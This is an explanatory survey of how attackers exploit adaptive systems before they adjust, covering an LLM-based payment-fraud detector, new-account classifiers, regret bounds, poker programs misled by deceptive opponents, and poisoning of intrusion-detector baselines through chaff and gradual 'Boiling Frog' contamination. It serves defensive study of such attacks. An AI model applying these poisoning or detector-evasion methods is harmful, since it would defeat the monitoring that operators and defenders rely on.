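# How adversaries exploit an adaptive AI system before it has adjusted to a new context

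## What the early window is and how to measure it

An adaptive AI system changes its behaviour in response to data it receives after deployment. Examples include fraud detectors that build a profile of each customer, intrusion detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like on a network, poker programs that model their opponents, and pricing algorithms that try out prices to see what sells. In a new context, every such system has little data about the customer, network, opponent or market, and it makes more mistakes than it will later. Attackers and competitors can exploit this period. Researchers in security, machine learning, game playing and economics have each studied part of how they do so, but seldom cite one another.

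Payment fraud is a clear example. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a fraud detector from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A large language model, whose weights never change, receives the details of one payment, up to 15 of the user's most recent payments, and a summary of how fast and how often the user has been paying. It returns a risk level from 1 to 5, and the system blocks the payment at 4 or 5. Many fraudulent payments look odd only when compared with the user's earlier payments, and a user who has just signed up has none.

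To measure how much the history helped, Tan and colleagues took 5,650 payments by users with at least three earlier payments and scored them again with the history removed. Recall, the share of frauds that the system catches, fell by 34.5 percentage points, which means the system missed about 77 more of the 223 frauds in that group. When they gave the model a different user's history instead, it blocked 60.6% of payments, compared with 4.5% with the right history. The model was evidently comparing each payment with that user's own habits.

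The early window is the period in a new context during which a system performs clearly worse than it will once it has adjusted. It usually makes more sense to count it in observations than in hours, since three payments can take a minute or a year. It also has no sharp end. Breuer, Tingley and colleagues (2023), in *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks via Multi-Class Preferential*, traced the whole curve for new Facebook accounts. Their classifier looks at which people a new account asks to befriend. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one, so that 0.5 is a coin toss. AUC passed 0.75 after an account had sent two requests, and reached about 0.9 once requests sent and received came to 20. Facebook's classifiers for long-established accounts exceed 0.98. (That last gap probably overstates the window,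 because Breuer and colleagues tested only on accounts that had already slipped past the filters at registration.)

Attackers also need time to succeed. Among fake accounts that ever befriend a real user, the median account sends and receives 29 requests before that first friendship. A classifier that is good after 20 requests has mostly closed the early window by then. Older methods, which rely on the friendships an account has already made, score below 0.6 on new users and leave the window open.

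### How systems adapt

In-context learning lets a model adapt using its current input, without changing its weights. The Coinbase detector adapts this way, using the payment history it is given. The adaptation is immediate and lasts only as long as the history stays in the input.

Online updating changes a model's parameters or estimates as each new observation arrives. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, use the standard step, which, without a term that keeps the parameters small, is

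w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) × ∇ℓ(t)

Here w stands for the parameters, ∇ℓ(t) is the direction in which the error on the current example grows fastest, and η(t) is the learning rate, or step size. Designers usually decrease η(t) over time, so early examples change the parameters more than later ones.

Running statistics are simpler: a count, an average, a typical range. An intrusion detector's baseline, its estimate of normal behaviour computed from past data, is often no more than this. The update for an average is

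new mean = old mean + (new value − old mean) / n

The first observation sets the mean outright and the hundredth moves it by a hundredth of the difference.

One product can use all of these at once, in which case it has several early windows. Tan and colleagues compared their detector with CatBoost, a decision-tree model that takes in rolling statistics about each user. They retrained one version of CatBoost monthly, which is similar to online updating but slower and done in batches, and they revised their own detector's rules weekly. In the eighth week of the test, there was a coordinated burst of small frauds, and that week's confirmed outcomes came too late to inform either the retraining or the rules. The detector's language model could still compare each payment with the user's recent ones. With both systems blocking the same number of payments, the detector caught 24 percentage points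 more of the burst than the retrained trees did. The burst therefore fell inside the early window of the retraining but largely outside that of the in-context history. The reverse is true for a new account, where the context is empty but the trees still have what they learned from other accounts.

### Three routes for an attacker

The simplest way to exploit an adaptive system is to act before it adjusts. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (Valizadeh and van Dijk, 2019) models this for a network under attack. Each move by the attacker succeeds with some probability, and each may give the defender a sample of the attack. The defender blocks the next move with probability f(l), where l is the number of samples so far, and f(l) stays at zero until l reaches a threshold L\*. If one move in ten succeeds, the defender captures a sample from every second move, and L\* is 100, then the attacker makes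 about 200 moves, 20 of them successful, before the defender blocks anything.

What happens afterwards depends on how well the defender learns. If f(l) approaches 1 fast enough, the progress an attacker has an even chance of making grows in proportion to L\* plus only the logarithm of the number of moves the attacker can make. If f(l) stalls below 1, a persistent attacker eventually gets through. The early window therefore accounts for most of the damage only when the defender eventually learns. This result comes from a model in which detection depends only on the number of samples, but the distinction between the two cases probably carries over to real networks.

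An attacker can also poison what the system learns first, by supplying data meant to teach it something false. Wang and Chaudhuri let a simulated attacker alter a limited number of examples in a stream and searched for the most damaging positions. These were mostly at the start when the learning rate shrank quickly, but at the end when the rate was constant or shrank slowly and the attacker cared only about the final model. Poisoning early data is worthwhile when the learner gives that data lasting weight, or when the attacker gains from every wrong decision the system makes as it learns.

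An attacker can also make the system start again. A fraudster whose account is blocked may open another, for which the system has no history. New identities can be very easy to create. Breuer and colleagues cite 6.1 billion fake accounts that Facebook disabled in a single year, more than twice its number of active users. A change of behaviour can have a similar effect without a new identity. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct answers, and it makes old data misleading. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes adversarial drift, where fraudsters adapt to the system's decisions, from natural drift, where honest customers change their habits. Either kind can reopen the early window.

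### Excess loss and regret

Comparing such different cases takes a common measure. Suppose that a system chooses in each round among N strategies, and that each strategy has a loss between 0 and 1 in that round. The excess loss is the system's expected loss in the round minus the loss of the best fixed strategy, meaning the one with the lowest total over all T rounds. Regret is the sum:

regret = Σ (system's expected loss in round t − best fixed strategy's loss in round t), for t = 1 to T

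Regret compares the system with the best fixed strategy, while the definition of the early window compares it with its own later performance. The two measures nearly agree in a stable context, because a system that learns well ends up close to the best fixed strategy. But if the context keeps changing, every fixed strategy may be poor, so a system can have low regret and still perform poorly.

Hedge, an algorithm that Freund and Schapire analysed, shows how small a learner can keep its regret. It starts with equal weight on all N strategies and picks one at random according to the weights. After each round it multiplies every strategy's weight by e^(−η × loss) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Neuteboom (2020), in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment*, gives the guarantee. If the learner knows T in advance and sets η = √(8 ln N / T),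 then

regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

For ten strategies, ln N is about 2.303. Over 100 rounds the bound is √(50 × 2.303), about 10.7, which comes to 0.107 per round. Over 10,000 rounds it is about 107, or 0.011 per round. (Other constants are in circulation. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a set of lecture notes, proves a bound exactly twice as large and leaves the tighter analysis as an exercise.)

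These figures are worst-case ceilings rather than forecasts. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on the √(T log N) rate against the worst possible sequence of losses. Many sequences are easier, such as one in which one strategy never loses and the other nine lose 1 in every round. For T = 100, η is about 0.43, and each round cuts the weight of a bad strategy, relative to the good one, to 65% of what it was. Hedge's expected loss is 0.9 in the first round, 0.51 in the sixth and 0.11 in the eleventh. The total is about 5.8, a little over half the ceiling.

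About 94% of that total falls in the first ten rounds. An adversary who left after ten rounds would take an average of 0.55 per round, compared with 0.058 over the full hundred. Regret, the sum of the excess loss, doesn't show this difference, so the excess loss per round matters too.

Because η depends on T, the figures 0.107 and 0.011 belong to two differently tuned learners and don't show one learner improving. The learner tuned for 10,000 rounds takes steps a tenth of the size, and in the same easy example it would give up 0.88 per round over the first ten. A learner with a better long-run guarantee can therefore have a worse early window. Designers can avoid fixing T in advance by shrinking η over time, which keeps regret below √(T ln N) at every T, a bound about 41% higher than when η is tuned to a known T. These results assume the learner sees what every strategy would have lost, whereas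 a bandit algorithm sees only the result of the option it chose.

### From a prior to an estimate

A system has to act before it has any data. Its prior is what it assumes about a new context until then. For a rate, such as the share of a merchant's payments that turn out to be fraudulent, a common choice is the Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. One can think of them as imaginary past observations, a frauds and b honest payments. After s real frauds and h real honest payments, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + h), and the estimated rate is

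(a + s) / (a + b + s + h)

With Beta(1, 19), a newcomer starts with an estimated fraud rate of 1/20, or 5%. Ten honest payments lower the estimate to 1/30, about 3.3%. A fraud on the very first payment would raise it to 2/21, about 9.5%. The imaginary observations count for less as real ones accumulate.

Suppose that half of a merchant's payments are fraudulent, and that the system cuts off any merchant whose estimated fraud rate reaches 25%. A system that starts from a Beta(1, 19) prior cuts the merchant off after 16 payments, eight of them fraudulent. A system that starts from Beta(10, 190), which has the same 5% mean but ten times the weight, takes 160 payments to do so.

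The sums cover a patient attacker too. After 100 honest payments, Beta(1, 19) has become Beta(1, 119), and a merchant who then turns half-fraudulent gets through 116 payments before the cut-off. By behaving well the attacker has made the window longer, which looks a lot like poisoning with genuine data. (The example flatters the system, which learns at once here which payments were frauds. Real confirmation can take weeks.)

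In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can also avoid having an early window by not adapting and instead playing an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each sign at random with equal probability. No opponent can beat that strategy on average at any point in the game, but it also wins nothing on average from someone who always throws rock. A player can win against such an opponent by adapting, but then has an early window.

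### Whether attackers time their acts

The problem has no standard name. Breuer and colleagues write of an "early detection paradox", Valizadeh and van Dijk of "delayed learning", and Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChequeMark*, of "cold-start" risk. Work under these names gives decent evidence that the window exists, though its size varies a great deal. In a test of cheque-fraud detection, Xu and colleagues, at the Royal Bank of Canada, raised the share of clients with accounts under 18 months old from 5.6% to 20.7%. The recall of a standard tree model fell from 0.943 to 0.898, which means it caught 79 of 88 frauds instead of 83. The data were wholly synthetic, so this is weak evidence of a small effect.

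Proof that attackers deliberately aim for the window is scarcer. If fraudsters favoured the moment when a detector has no history, fraud should be densest among first payments. Subtracting the groups that Tan and colleagues report from one another gives this:

| Earlier payments by the user | Payments | Frauds | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,877 | 297 | 5.05% |
| One | 2,872 | 170 | 5.92% |
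| Two | 1,741 | 123 | 7.06% |
| Three or more | 5,650 | 223 | 3.95% |

First payments do not stand out. Their rate is almost the same as the 5.03% for all payments with some history behind them. Fraud is rarer from the fourth payment on, but that need not reflect anyone's timing: confirmed fraud usually puts a user on a denylist, so few fraudulent accounts grow old. The sample also contains only payments that earlier checks had allowed, and those checks may be harder on newcomers. (The rates are far above real ones, because Tan and colleagues kept every confirmed fraud and only some of the honest payments.)

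Xu and colleagues note that fraudsters often nurture a healthy credit profile for months or years before they strike, and *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), on a model for payment data, treats "account nurturing" as its own category. Other attackers move quickly. In one history from the same paper, an attacker was rejected twice, changed the card and then the device, and got a payment through 120 seconds after the first attempt. Few systems that learn from confirmed fraud could have adjusted in that time, but someone with a stack of stolen cards has reason to hurry whether or not a model is learning. Better evidence that attackers time their attacks around a model's learning would come from their own accounts of their methods, or from attacks that shifted when a defender changed its update schedule.

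## Poker programs that model an opponent from few hands

A poker program can play an equilibrium strategy from the first hand, or it can learn how its opponent plays and try to win more. Learning is slow because the program has little data. A match against a person may last only 50 or 100 hands, and over so few hands luck affects the results much more than skill does. When the opponent folds, the program doesn't see the folded cards, so it can't tell how good the hand was.

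### Learning a fixed opponent in Kuhn poker

Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, measured how long a program takes to learn how its opponent plays Kuhn poker, a very small game that includes bluffing. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. The program, which always acts first in these experiments, either bets one more chip or passes. If it bets, the opponent can call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or fold and lose the chip already in the pot. If the program passes, the opponent can also pass or bet. If both pass, the higher card wins. If the opponent bets, the program has to call or fold.

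Some choices never help, such as folding a king. Without them, three probabilities describe the program's strategy: α, that it bets with a jack (a bluff); β, that it calls with a queen after passing; and γ, that it bets with a king. Two more describe the opponent's: η, that it calls a bet with a queen, and ξ, that it bluffs with a jack after a pass. Averaging over the six possible deals gives the program's expected result in chips per hand:

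[α(1 − 3η) + β(3ξ − 1) + γ(η − ξ) − ξ] / 6

The opponent's only equilibrium strategy is η = ξ = 1/3, which makes the first three terms zero and leaves −1/18. The program has a family of equilibrium strategies, with α = γ/3 and β = (1 + γ)/3 for any γ from 0 to 1. Each loses exactly 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) per hand, whatever η and ξ are.

To do better, the program has to leave equilibrium. By the formula, it should bluff with a jack if η is below 1/3, call with a queen if ξ is above 1/3, and bet with a king if η is greater than ξ. These comparisons divide the opponent's possible strategies into six regions, each with its own best response, the strategy that wins the most against opponents in that region. Hoehn and colleagues picked one opponent at random from each region, and all six kept to a fixed strategy. Most of the published results are for an opponent with η = 0.17 and ξ = 0.2,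 against whom the best response wins about 0.048 chips per hand.

Hoehn and colleagues compared two ways of learning. Parameter learning estimates η and ξ from the opponent's decisions, starting each estimate from a Beta prior worth two imaginary decisions, and then plays the best response to the estimates. Strategy learning uses only the winnings to choose among seven fixed strategies, the six best responses and one equilibrium strategy. It does this with Exp3, a bandit algorithm that keeps a score for each strategy and plays higher-scoring ones more often, but chooses at random in a fixed share of hands (75% here). After each hand, Exp3 divides the winnings by the probability of having chosen the strategy it played, multiplies the result by a constant, and adds it to that strategy's score. The division keeps rarely tried strategies from being at a disadvantage. To steady the scores over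 short matches, Hoehn and colleagues kept a separate score for each card and gave credit to every strategy that would have made the same play.

With both parameter learning and strategy learning, the program explored up to a certain hand, then stopped learning and exploited what it had found. Against one opponent, parameter learning needed about 200 hands to come near the best response, while strategy learning had not done so after 900. Against most of the other five opponents, learning took longer, and parameter learning needed several hundred hands.

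The noise in the winnings is probably a large part of the difference. Every hand of Kuhn poker wins or loses at least one chip, so an edge of 0.048 chips per hand takes at least 1,700 hands to stand two standard errors clear of zero. The opponent's decisions are more informative, but they're scarce too. When the program explores, each of η and ξ comes into play in one hand out of four, or about 12 times in 50 hands. Twelve decisions give an estimate of η with a standard error of about 0.1, and the true value is only 0.16 below the line at 1/3. Folding hides some of these decisions as well. If the program has bet with a king and the opponent folds, the folded card could be a jack or a queen. (If the program has bet with a jack, the folded card must be the queen, since a king would have called. Larger games rarely allow such deductions.)

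A program can do well without finding the best response, though. With parameter learning, switching from exploring to exploiting at about hand 50 gave close to the best total in matches of 50, 100, 200 and 400 hands, and it worked against all six opponents. A program that exploited from the first hand would have acted on its prior alone, in which η and ξ are both 1/2. It would have called with every queen and lost about 0.1 chips per hand to the opponent above, almost twice the equilibrium loss. Exploring loses only about 0.02 chips per hand to the same opponent. A program that switches at hand 50 never exploits in a 50-hand match, but it still loses only about 1 chip, compared with 2.8 at equilibrium.

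A program can also explore while playing some equilibrium strategies. With γ = 0 it never makes the first bet, so it never learns whether the opponent calls with a queen. Equilibrium strategies with γ above 0.7 led to higher winnings against every opponent that Hoehn and colleagues tried, although all equilibrium strategies have the same guaranteed value.

### Weak and strong priors

Hoehn and colleagues also tested four priors against the opponent with η = 0.17 and ξ = 0.2, in matches of 200 hands. The "default" priors set both parameters to 0.5, and the "bad" priors set η to 0.7. Each had a weak version, which counted as two imaginary decisions, and a strong version, which counted as 20. Both weak priors clearly did better than both strong ones, and the strong bad prior did worst.

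Against this opponent the program should bluff with its jacks, but it will only do so once its estimate of η drops below 1/3. If the opponent calls 17% of the time, the estimate takes about 3 decisions to fall that far from the weak default prior, 21 from the strong default prior and 45 from the strong bad one. Such a decision comes up once every four hands, so 45 of them take about 180 hands, and by then the match is nearly over.

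None of the four priors was close to the opponent's real strategy, so the study can't show how much a strong, accurate prior would have helped. Hoehn and colleagues do point out that a few unlucky early observations can overturn a prior that is accurate but weak.

### A second early window in Texas Hold'em

Limit Texas Hold'em is a full-scale game with about 10^18 states, whereas in Kuhn poker a program has only two numbers to learn about its opponent. *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) describes a Hold'em program that plays an approximate equilibrium for the first 1,000 hands of a 3,000-hand match while counting the opponent's actions. It then assumes that the opponent plays like the equilibrium except where the counts show otherwise, and plays a best response to that model, updating every 50 hands. It beat all seven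 opponents by more than a program that played the approximate equilibrium throughout. Against Dr. Sahbak, a weak entrant in a 2008 computer poker competition, it won 1.156 small bets per hand instead of 0.665.

Against two of the seven, however, its win rate dropped for several hundred hands after the switch. The equilibrium strategy rarely gets into long exchanges of raises, so after 1,000 hands the program still had almost no data on them. In hand 1,006 against an opponent that always raised, it held nothing better than a ten but kept raising on the last card, because its model predicted that the opponent would fold weak hands there, as an equilibrium player would. It lost a large pot. The program had enough data by then on common situations, but its new strategy made previously rare ones common, so it went through a second period of playing with too little data.

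### Opponents who teach a false pattern

All of these opponents kept to one strategy. An opponent that knows the program is learning can teach it something false. For example, in a 200-hand match of Kuhn poker against a parameter learner that switches from exploring to exploiting at hand 50, the opponent could spend the first 50 hands never calling with a queen and never bluffing with a jack. Both sides would break even on average over those hands. An equilibrium player would have earned 1/18 of a chip per hand, so the opponent gives up about 2.8 chips by misleading the program.

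The program calculates that its best strategy is to bluff with every jack and fold every queen, for an expected win of 1/6 of a chip per hand. At hand 51 the opponent starts to call with every queen and bluff with every jack. This wins the opponent half a chip per hand, or 75 chips over the remaining 150 hands, compared with 8.3 for an equilibrium player. A program that kept learning would lose much less, but the opponent recoups what it gave up to deceive the program if the program takes even seven hands to react.

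Ganzfried and Sandholm call this the "get-taught-and-exploited problem", a term they credit to a 2007 article by Sandholm. It is a form of poisoning that requires no access to the program's data, because the program learns from the opponent's own play.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Risking only past winnings is not a safe defence, because the winnings may be luck. Ganzfried and Sandholm give the example of a program that is $50 ahead after 50 of 100 rounds and then accepts a risk of up to $1 per round. If the opponent was playing an equilibrium strategy all along, the $50 did not come from the opponent's mistakes, and a program that then deviates from equilibrium can expect to do worse over the whole match than if it had not. They concluded in 2011 that no program could exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game, the average result that equilibrium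 play secures.

They later overturned that conclusion themselves. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, replaced winnings with gifts. A gift is what an opponent loses, on average, by making a mistake that costs it something even against an equilibrium strategy. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe how the algorithm works. It keeps a running total of gifts, k, which starts at zero. Before each round it works out the best response to its model of the opponent and the exploitability of that response, which is how far below the value of the game a perfect opponent could push it. If k covers the exploitability, the program plays the best response. Otherwise it plays an equilibrium strategy. After the round it updates the total:

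new k = old k + (average payoff of the program's strategy against what the opponent did) − (value of the game)

Using an average payoff instead of the actual winnings removes the effect of luck. Since k never falls below zero, the program's expected total never falls below what equilibrium play guarantees.

Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option, making no sign, which loses a point to any sign. The program starts by choosing rock, paper or scissors at random. If the opponent makes no sign, k rises to 1. If the program estimates that the opponent favours rock, it can now risk playing paper. If the opponent plays scissors, the program loses one point, k returns to zero and the program goes back to choosing at random.

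In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, k stays at zero and the program has nothing to risk, because choosing randomly among the three signs gains nothing even against someone who always throws rock. k also stays at zero against all six opponents in the Kuhn experiments, because the equilibrium strategies lose 1/18 per hand whatever η and ξ are. A strictly safe program would therefore play equilibrium against them forever, although a best response would do better against every one of them. Poker adds another difficulty, because the version that Jeary and Turrini describe needs to see the opponent's cards after each hand to calculate the gift, and a fold hides them.

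Several methods therefore accept a small loss. McCracken and Bowling, in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, introduced the ε-safe strategy, whose exploitability is at most ε. Their algorithm adjusts ε in much the same way as k, but adds a shrinking allowance each round, for instance β/t in round t, where β is a constant. The average allowance tends to zero, so the method is safe in the limit, but it can still incur a loss in a finite match. With β = 1, the allowance adds up to about 5.9 units over 200 rounds, and half of that comes in the first ten, when the model of the opponent is least accurate.

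Another approach is to cap the total loss. *BL-WoLF*, a framework for learning in zero-sum games, rates a learner by how much it can expect to lose because it doesn't know at first which game it is playing. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proves that a program can keep its expected loss within a constant, however long the match, and still win at a steady rate from a weak opponent in the long run. The proof covers games like rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium uses every option, and the guarantee of winning assumes that the opponent doesn't react to the program. The program mixes its equilibrium strategy with a learner's strategy. The learner's share starts at 1/R and doubles each time the results suggest that equilibrium play is missing out on enough winnings. R is (1/δ)√(2T ln A), where T is the number of rounds, A the number of options and δ the smallest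 probability in the equilibrium strategy.

For rock-paper-scissors over 10,000 rounds, R is about 445. Against someone who throws rock every time, the learner's share would be only about 7% at the end, by a rough calculation from the constants in the proof. Over a million rounds, its share would reach 100% after about 230,000. The learner can therefore gain something at rock-paper-scissors, but hardly within the length of a match between people.

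### Search-based versions and their measured exploitability

Strong programs for large poker games compute a strategy for the whole game beforehand, called a blueprint, and then use search during play to improve their strategy for the rest of the game. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adds exploitation to this search. Its method, Safe Exploitation Search, uses a model of the opponent only to estimate which cards the opponent is likely to hold when the search begins, without assumptions about the opponent's later decisions. A weight from 0 to 1 sets how much the search optimizes against those likely cards rather than guarding against the worst case.

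They compared it with a variant that also trusted the model's forecast of the opponent's later decisions. The model was slightly wrong in both cases, with an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Weight on exploiting | Exploitability, Safe Exploitation Search | Winnings, Safe Exploitation Search | Exploitability, trusting variant | Winnings, trusting variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4 | 5.2 | 29.4 | 5.2 |
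| 0.3 | 28.1 | 6.2 | 34.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 42.0 | 6.0 | 134.4 | −27.2 |
| 1 | 55.1 | 3.3 | 981.5 | −88.9 |

At full weight, the trusting variant became 33 times as exploitable as it was at zero weight, and it lost heavily even to the opponent it was modelling. Safe Exploitation Search didn't quite double its exploitability. But its gains from exploiting were small, and they shrank when the weight went too high. (The weight doesn't mean exactly the same thing in the two methods, so the rows are only roughly comparable.)

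*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a weaker standard of safety, under which adapting must not make the program more exploitable than its blueprint. In a large game the blueprint is already exploitable, because nobody can compute an exact equilibrium. Suppose that a flawed blueprint for rock-paper-scissors plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. It loses an average of 1/4 of a point per round to someone who always throws scissors. Switching to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 wins an average of 1/4 per round from that opponent, and a perfect opponent could still win no more than 1/4 per round on average, as before.

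The search method OX-Search rejects any change that would let a perfect opponent do better than against the blueprint, whatever cards that opponent holds. In tests on Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards and two betting rounds, and on the larger Flop Hold'em, its exploitability stayed below the blueprint's even when the opponent model was badly wrong. An opponent who teaches it a false pattern therefore gains nothing beyond what the blueprint already allowed. When the model was nearly right, however, a less cautious method won more in Leduc.

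Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to adapt to an opponent as it accumulates counts of their folds, calls and raises. Against 12 fixed opponents in Leduc, it won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium strategy did on the same deals. Most of that gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, and the average gain against the other eleven was 0.041. It did worse than the equilibrium strategy by 0.171 against an opponent who called slightly too often, and by 0.050 against an equilibrium player. The paper's description of this as near-equilibrium safety seems generous.

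Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, added a direct check on how much the program could lose. Their program counts an opponent's habit as real only when a confidence interval clearly separates its frequency from the equilibrium frequency. It then uses a form of data-biased response to compute a cautious counter-strategy, which treats the opponent model as right only part of the time. Before playing this strategy, the program calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and discards it if that amount exceeds a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's profit, but it can't push the expected loss over the budget.

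In one of their tests, a scripted opponent in Leduc used the deception described above, displaying a strong bias until the program adapted and then playing a best response. The budgeted program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand. The same program without a budget lost an average of 1.25, and up to 3.24 in a single hand. An opponent that recomputed its best response whenever the program changed strategy won up to 0.063 chips per hand from the budgeted version and an average of 1.79 from the unbudgeted one. This is the best evidence so far that a program can adapt without being easy to deceive, at least in games small enough for the exact calculation.

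But the protection doesn't shorten the early window. Against 24 fixed opponents over 800 hands, the budgeted program won 0.209 chips per hand above equilibrium by the end, while a player with perfect knowledge of each opponent would have won 1.169. It found nothing it could profitably exploit in 11 of them. Li and Huang estimate that a shift in one habit from 10% to 28% takes about 1,000 observations to confirm, and 800 hands supply only tens for each type of situation. Against 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions, the program had adapted to 1 after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made a blunder worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a best response, but so rarely that after 800 hands the program was still playing equilibrium and had won nothing from any of them.

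## Intrusion detectors and image models that learn normal values from their first data

A poker program can play an equilibrium strategy while it learns, but many intrusion detectors have no such fallback, because what counts as suspicious on a network depends on what usually happens there. They estimate an average and a spread from their first data, and later raise an alarm when a measurement falls far outside that range. Some image models similarly estimate normal values from the pictures they receive. Anyone who supplies part of the data to either kind of system can influence what it treats as normal.

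### Silent training periods

Microsoft Sentinel, a service that searches a company's security logs for signs of attack, has rules that work this way. One counts failed logins on each computer. When Microsoft introduced the rules, it gave the example of a device with 66 failed logins in 24 hours. The device had recorded none in the previous 21 days, so the expected number was zero, and the rule flagged a possible attempt to guess passwords.

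Sentinel reports such anomalies only after a rule's training period, which is typically 7 to 21 days according to Microsoft's documentation. Some other products wait longer. Skyhigh Security's product for monitoring the use of cloud services trains for 30 days on each new user and generates no anomalies in that time, according to the company's *Frequently Asked Questions about Anomalies*.

| Product | What it monitors | Data it needs first |
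|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Activity in Exchange, Microsoft's email system | 7 days |
| Sentinel | New local accounts; downloads through a company VPN | 14 days |
| Sentinel | Logins, failed logins, calls to Amazon's cloud | 21 days |
| Skyhigh | A new user | 30 days |
| Skyhigh | A new cloud service, for users who already have a baseline | 7 days and 1,000 activities |

The main reason to wait is probably to reduce false alarms. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a user's activity for the day is more than three standard deviations above that user's average, and that ordinary activity follows a bell curve. If the detector had the exact average and standard deviation, about 0.13% of ordinary days would set it off. If it estimated both from three days of data, 6.1% would. The figure falls to 1.5% after 7 days and 0.4% after 21. In a company with 10,000 employees, that means about 610 false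 alarms a day after three days, 155 after a week and 41 after three weeks.

Skyhigh's product can go without raising alerts for longer than the stated period. If a user doesn't perform a type of activity, such as uploading files, in the first 30 days, the product sets no threshold for it. Once the user starts, the product waits until the next refresh to set one, and refreshes are two months apart.

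A company still has some protection in the meantime. Rules that look for a fixed pattern need no baseline, and some of Sentinel's other detections compare users with their peers, which gives a newcomer a provisional baseline. The makers' figures show how long a detector raises no alerts, but not how often an intruder is active during that time.

### When an intruder's activity becomes part of the baseline

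An intruder who is active during the training period sets off no alarm at the time, and the detector learns to treat the intruder's activity as normal once the period ends. If someone had been guessing passwords on the device in Microsoft's example 60 times a day throughout training, 66 failed logins in a day would have looked ordinary.

How long this lasts depends on how quickly the product drops old data. Sentinel's failed-login rule trains on the previous 21 days, so each day's activity drops out after three weeks. Skyhigh updates its thresholds only every two months. But a baseline that keeps taking in new data can also shift slowly later on. Analysts' corrections may not help either, because marking an anomaly in Skyhigh's product as a false positive or as resolved currently has no effect on the detection engine.

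Contamination can distort the standard deviation more than the average. Suppose that traffic on a link averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 10. A detector that sets its alarm line three standard deviations above the average would put it at 130. During the silent period, an intruder adds 100 units in one interval out of ten. The average rises by only 10%, to 110, but the standard deviation more than triples, to about 31.6, and the alarm line rises to about 205.

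### Poisoning a backbone network's detector

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues ran the classic experiments on poisoning a baseline in *ANTIDOTE* (2009). They studied a detector on data from Abilene, an American research network. Traffic could enter and leave at any of 12 sites, giving 144 flows, one for each pair of entry and exit sites. The detector received only the total traffic on each of 54 links, measured every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week.

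It used principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the combinations of links along which traffic varies the most. On Abilene, four such patterns accounted for most of the variation. The detector treated anything that fitted them as normal and raised an alarm when the rest was too large:

alarm if ‖y − (the part of y that the four patterns explain)‖² > Q

Here y lists how far the traffic on each link is from its average, and Q is a threshold computed from the training data. Each week, the detector relearned its patterns from scratch using the previous week's data, excluding anything it had flagged.

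The attacker in these experiments wants to flood a victim with traffic along one of the 144 flows. During the week before the flood, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same flow. The chaff makes that flow vary more, so the patterns PCA learns shift towards that flow, and the detector then counts part of the flood as normal variation.

Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned one week of real traffic, then tested the detector on the next week by simulating a flood on every flow at every five-minute interval. They chose two weeks in which the unpoisoned detector performed at its best. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), an earlier summary of the work, reports that the unpoisoned detector missed 4% of floods. It also describes an attacker who could see only the traffic at the point of entry and added chaff when that traffic was already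 heavy. Adding 4% to the traffic on the poisoned links doubled the share of floods missed, and adding 10% raised it to 24%.

Rubinstein and colleagues also modelled an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. This attacker raised the share of missed floods to 38% by adding 10% more traffic, and to about 90% by adding 30%. The researchers call those capabilities unrealistic and included them to find the limits of the method. They also expected someone to notice 30% extra traffic.

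A slower version, the "Boiling Frog" attack, needed less chaff at a time. The attacker starts with an amount too small for the detector to flag. That chaff stays in the training data, so the next week's detector tolerates a little more. When the attacker increased the chaff by 5% a week for three weeks, half of the floods escaped detection.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested the slow attack on synthetic traffic with no lasting trends, because real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that PCA didn't work reliably from week to week even without an attacker. They argue that steady traffic is the easy case for a detector, which makes its failure there stronger evidence against it. That seems right, but the test doesn't show how well the slow attack works when real changes keep disturbing the baseline. PCA's unreliability on the real traffic also suggests that this detector would have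 been of limited use on Abilene anyway.

### A baseline built on medians

The defence that gave the 2009 paper its name replaces averages with medians. ANTIDOTE chooses its patterns by the median absolute deviation instead of the variance:

spread = 1.486 × median of |r − median(r)|

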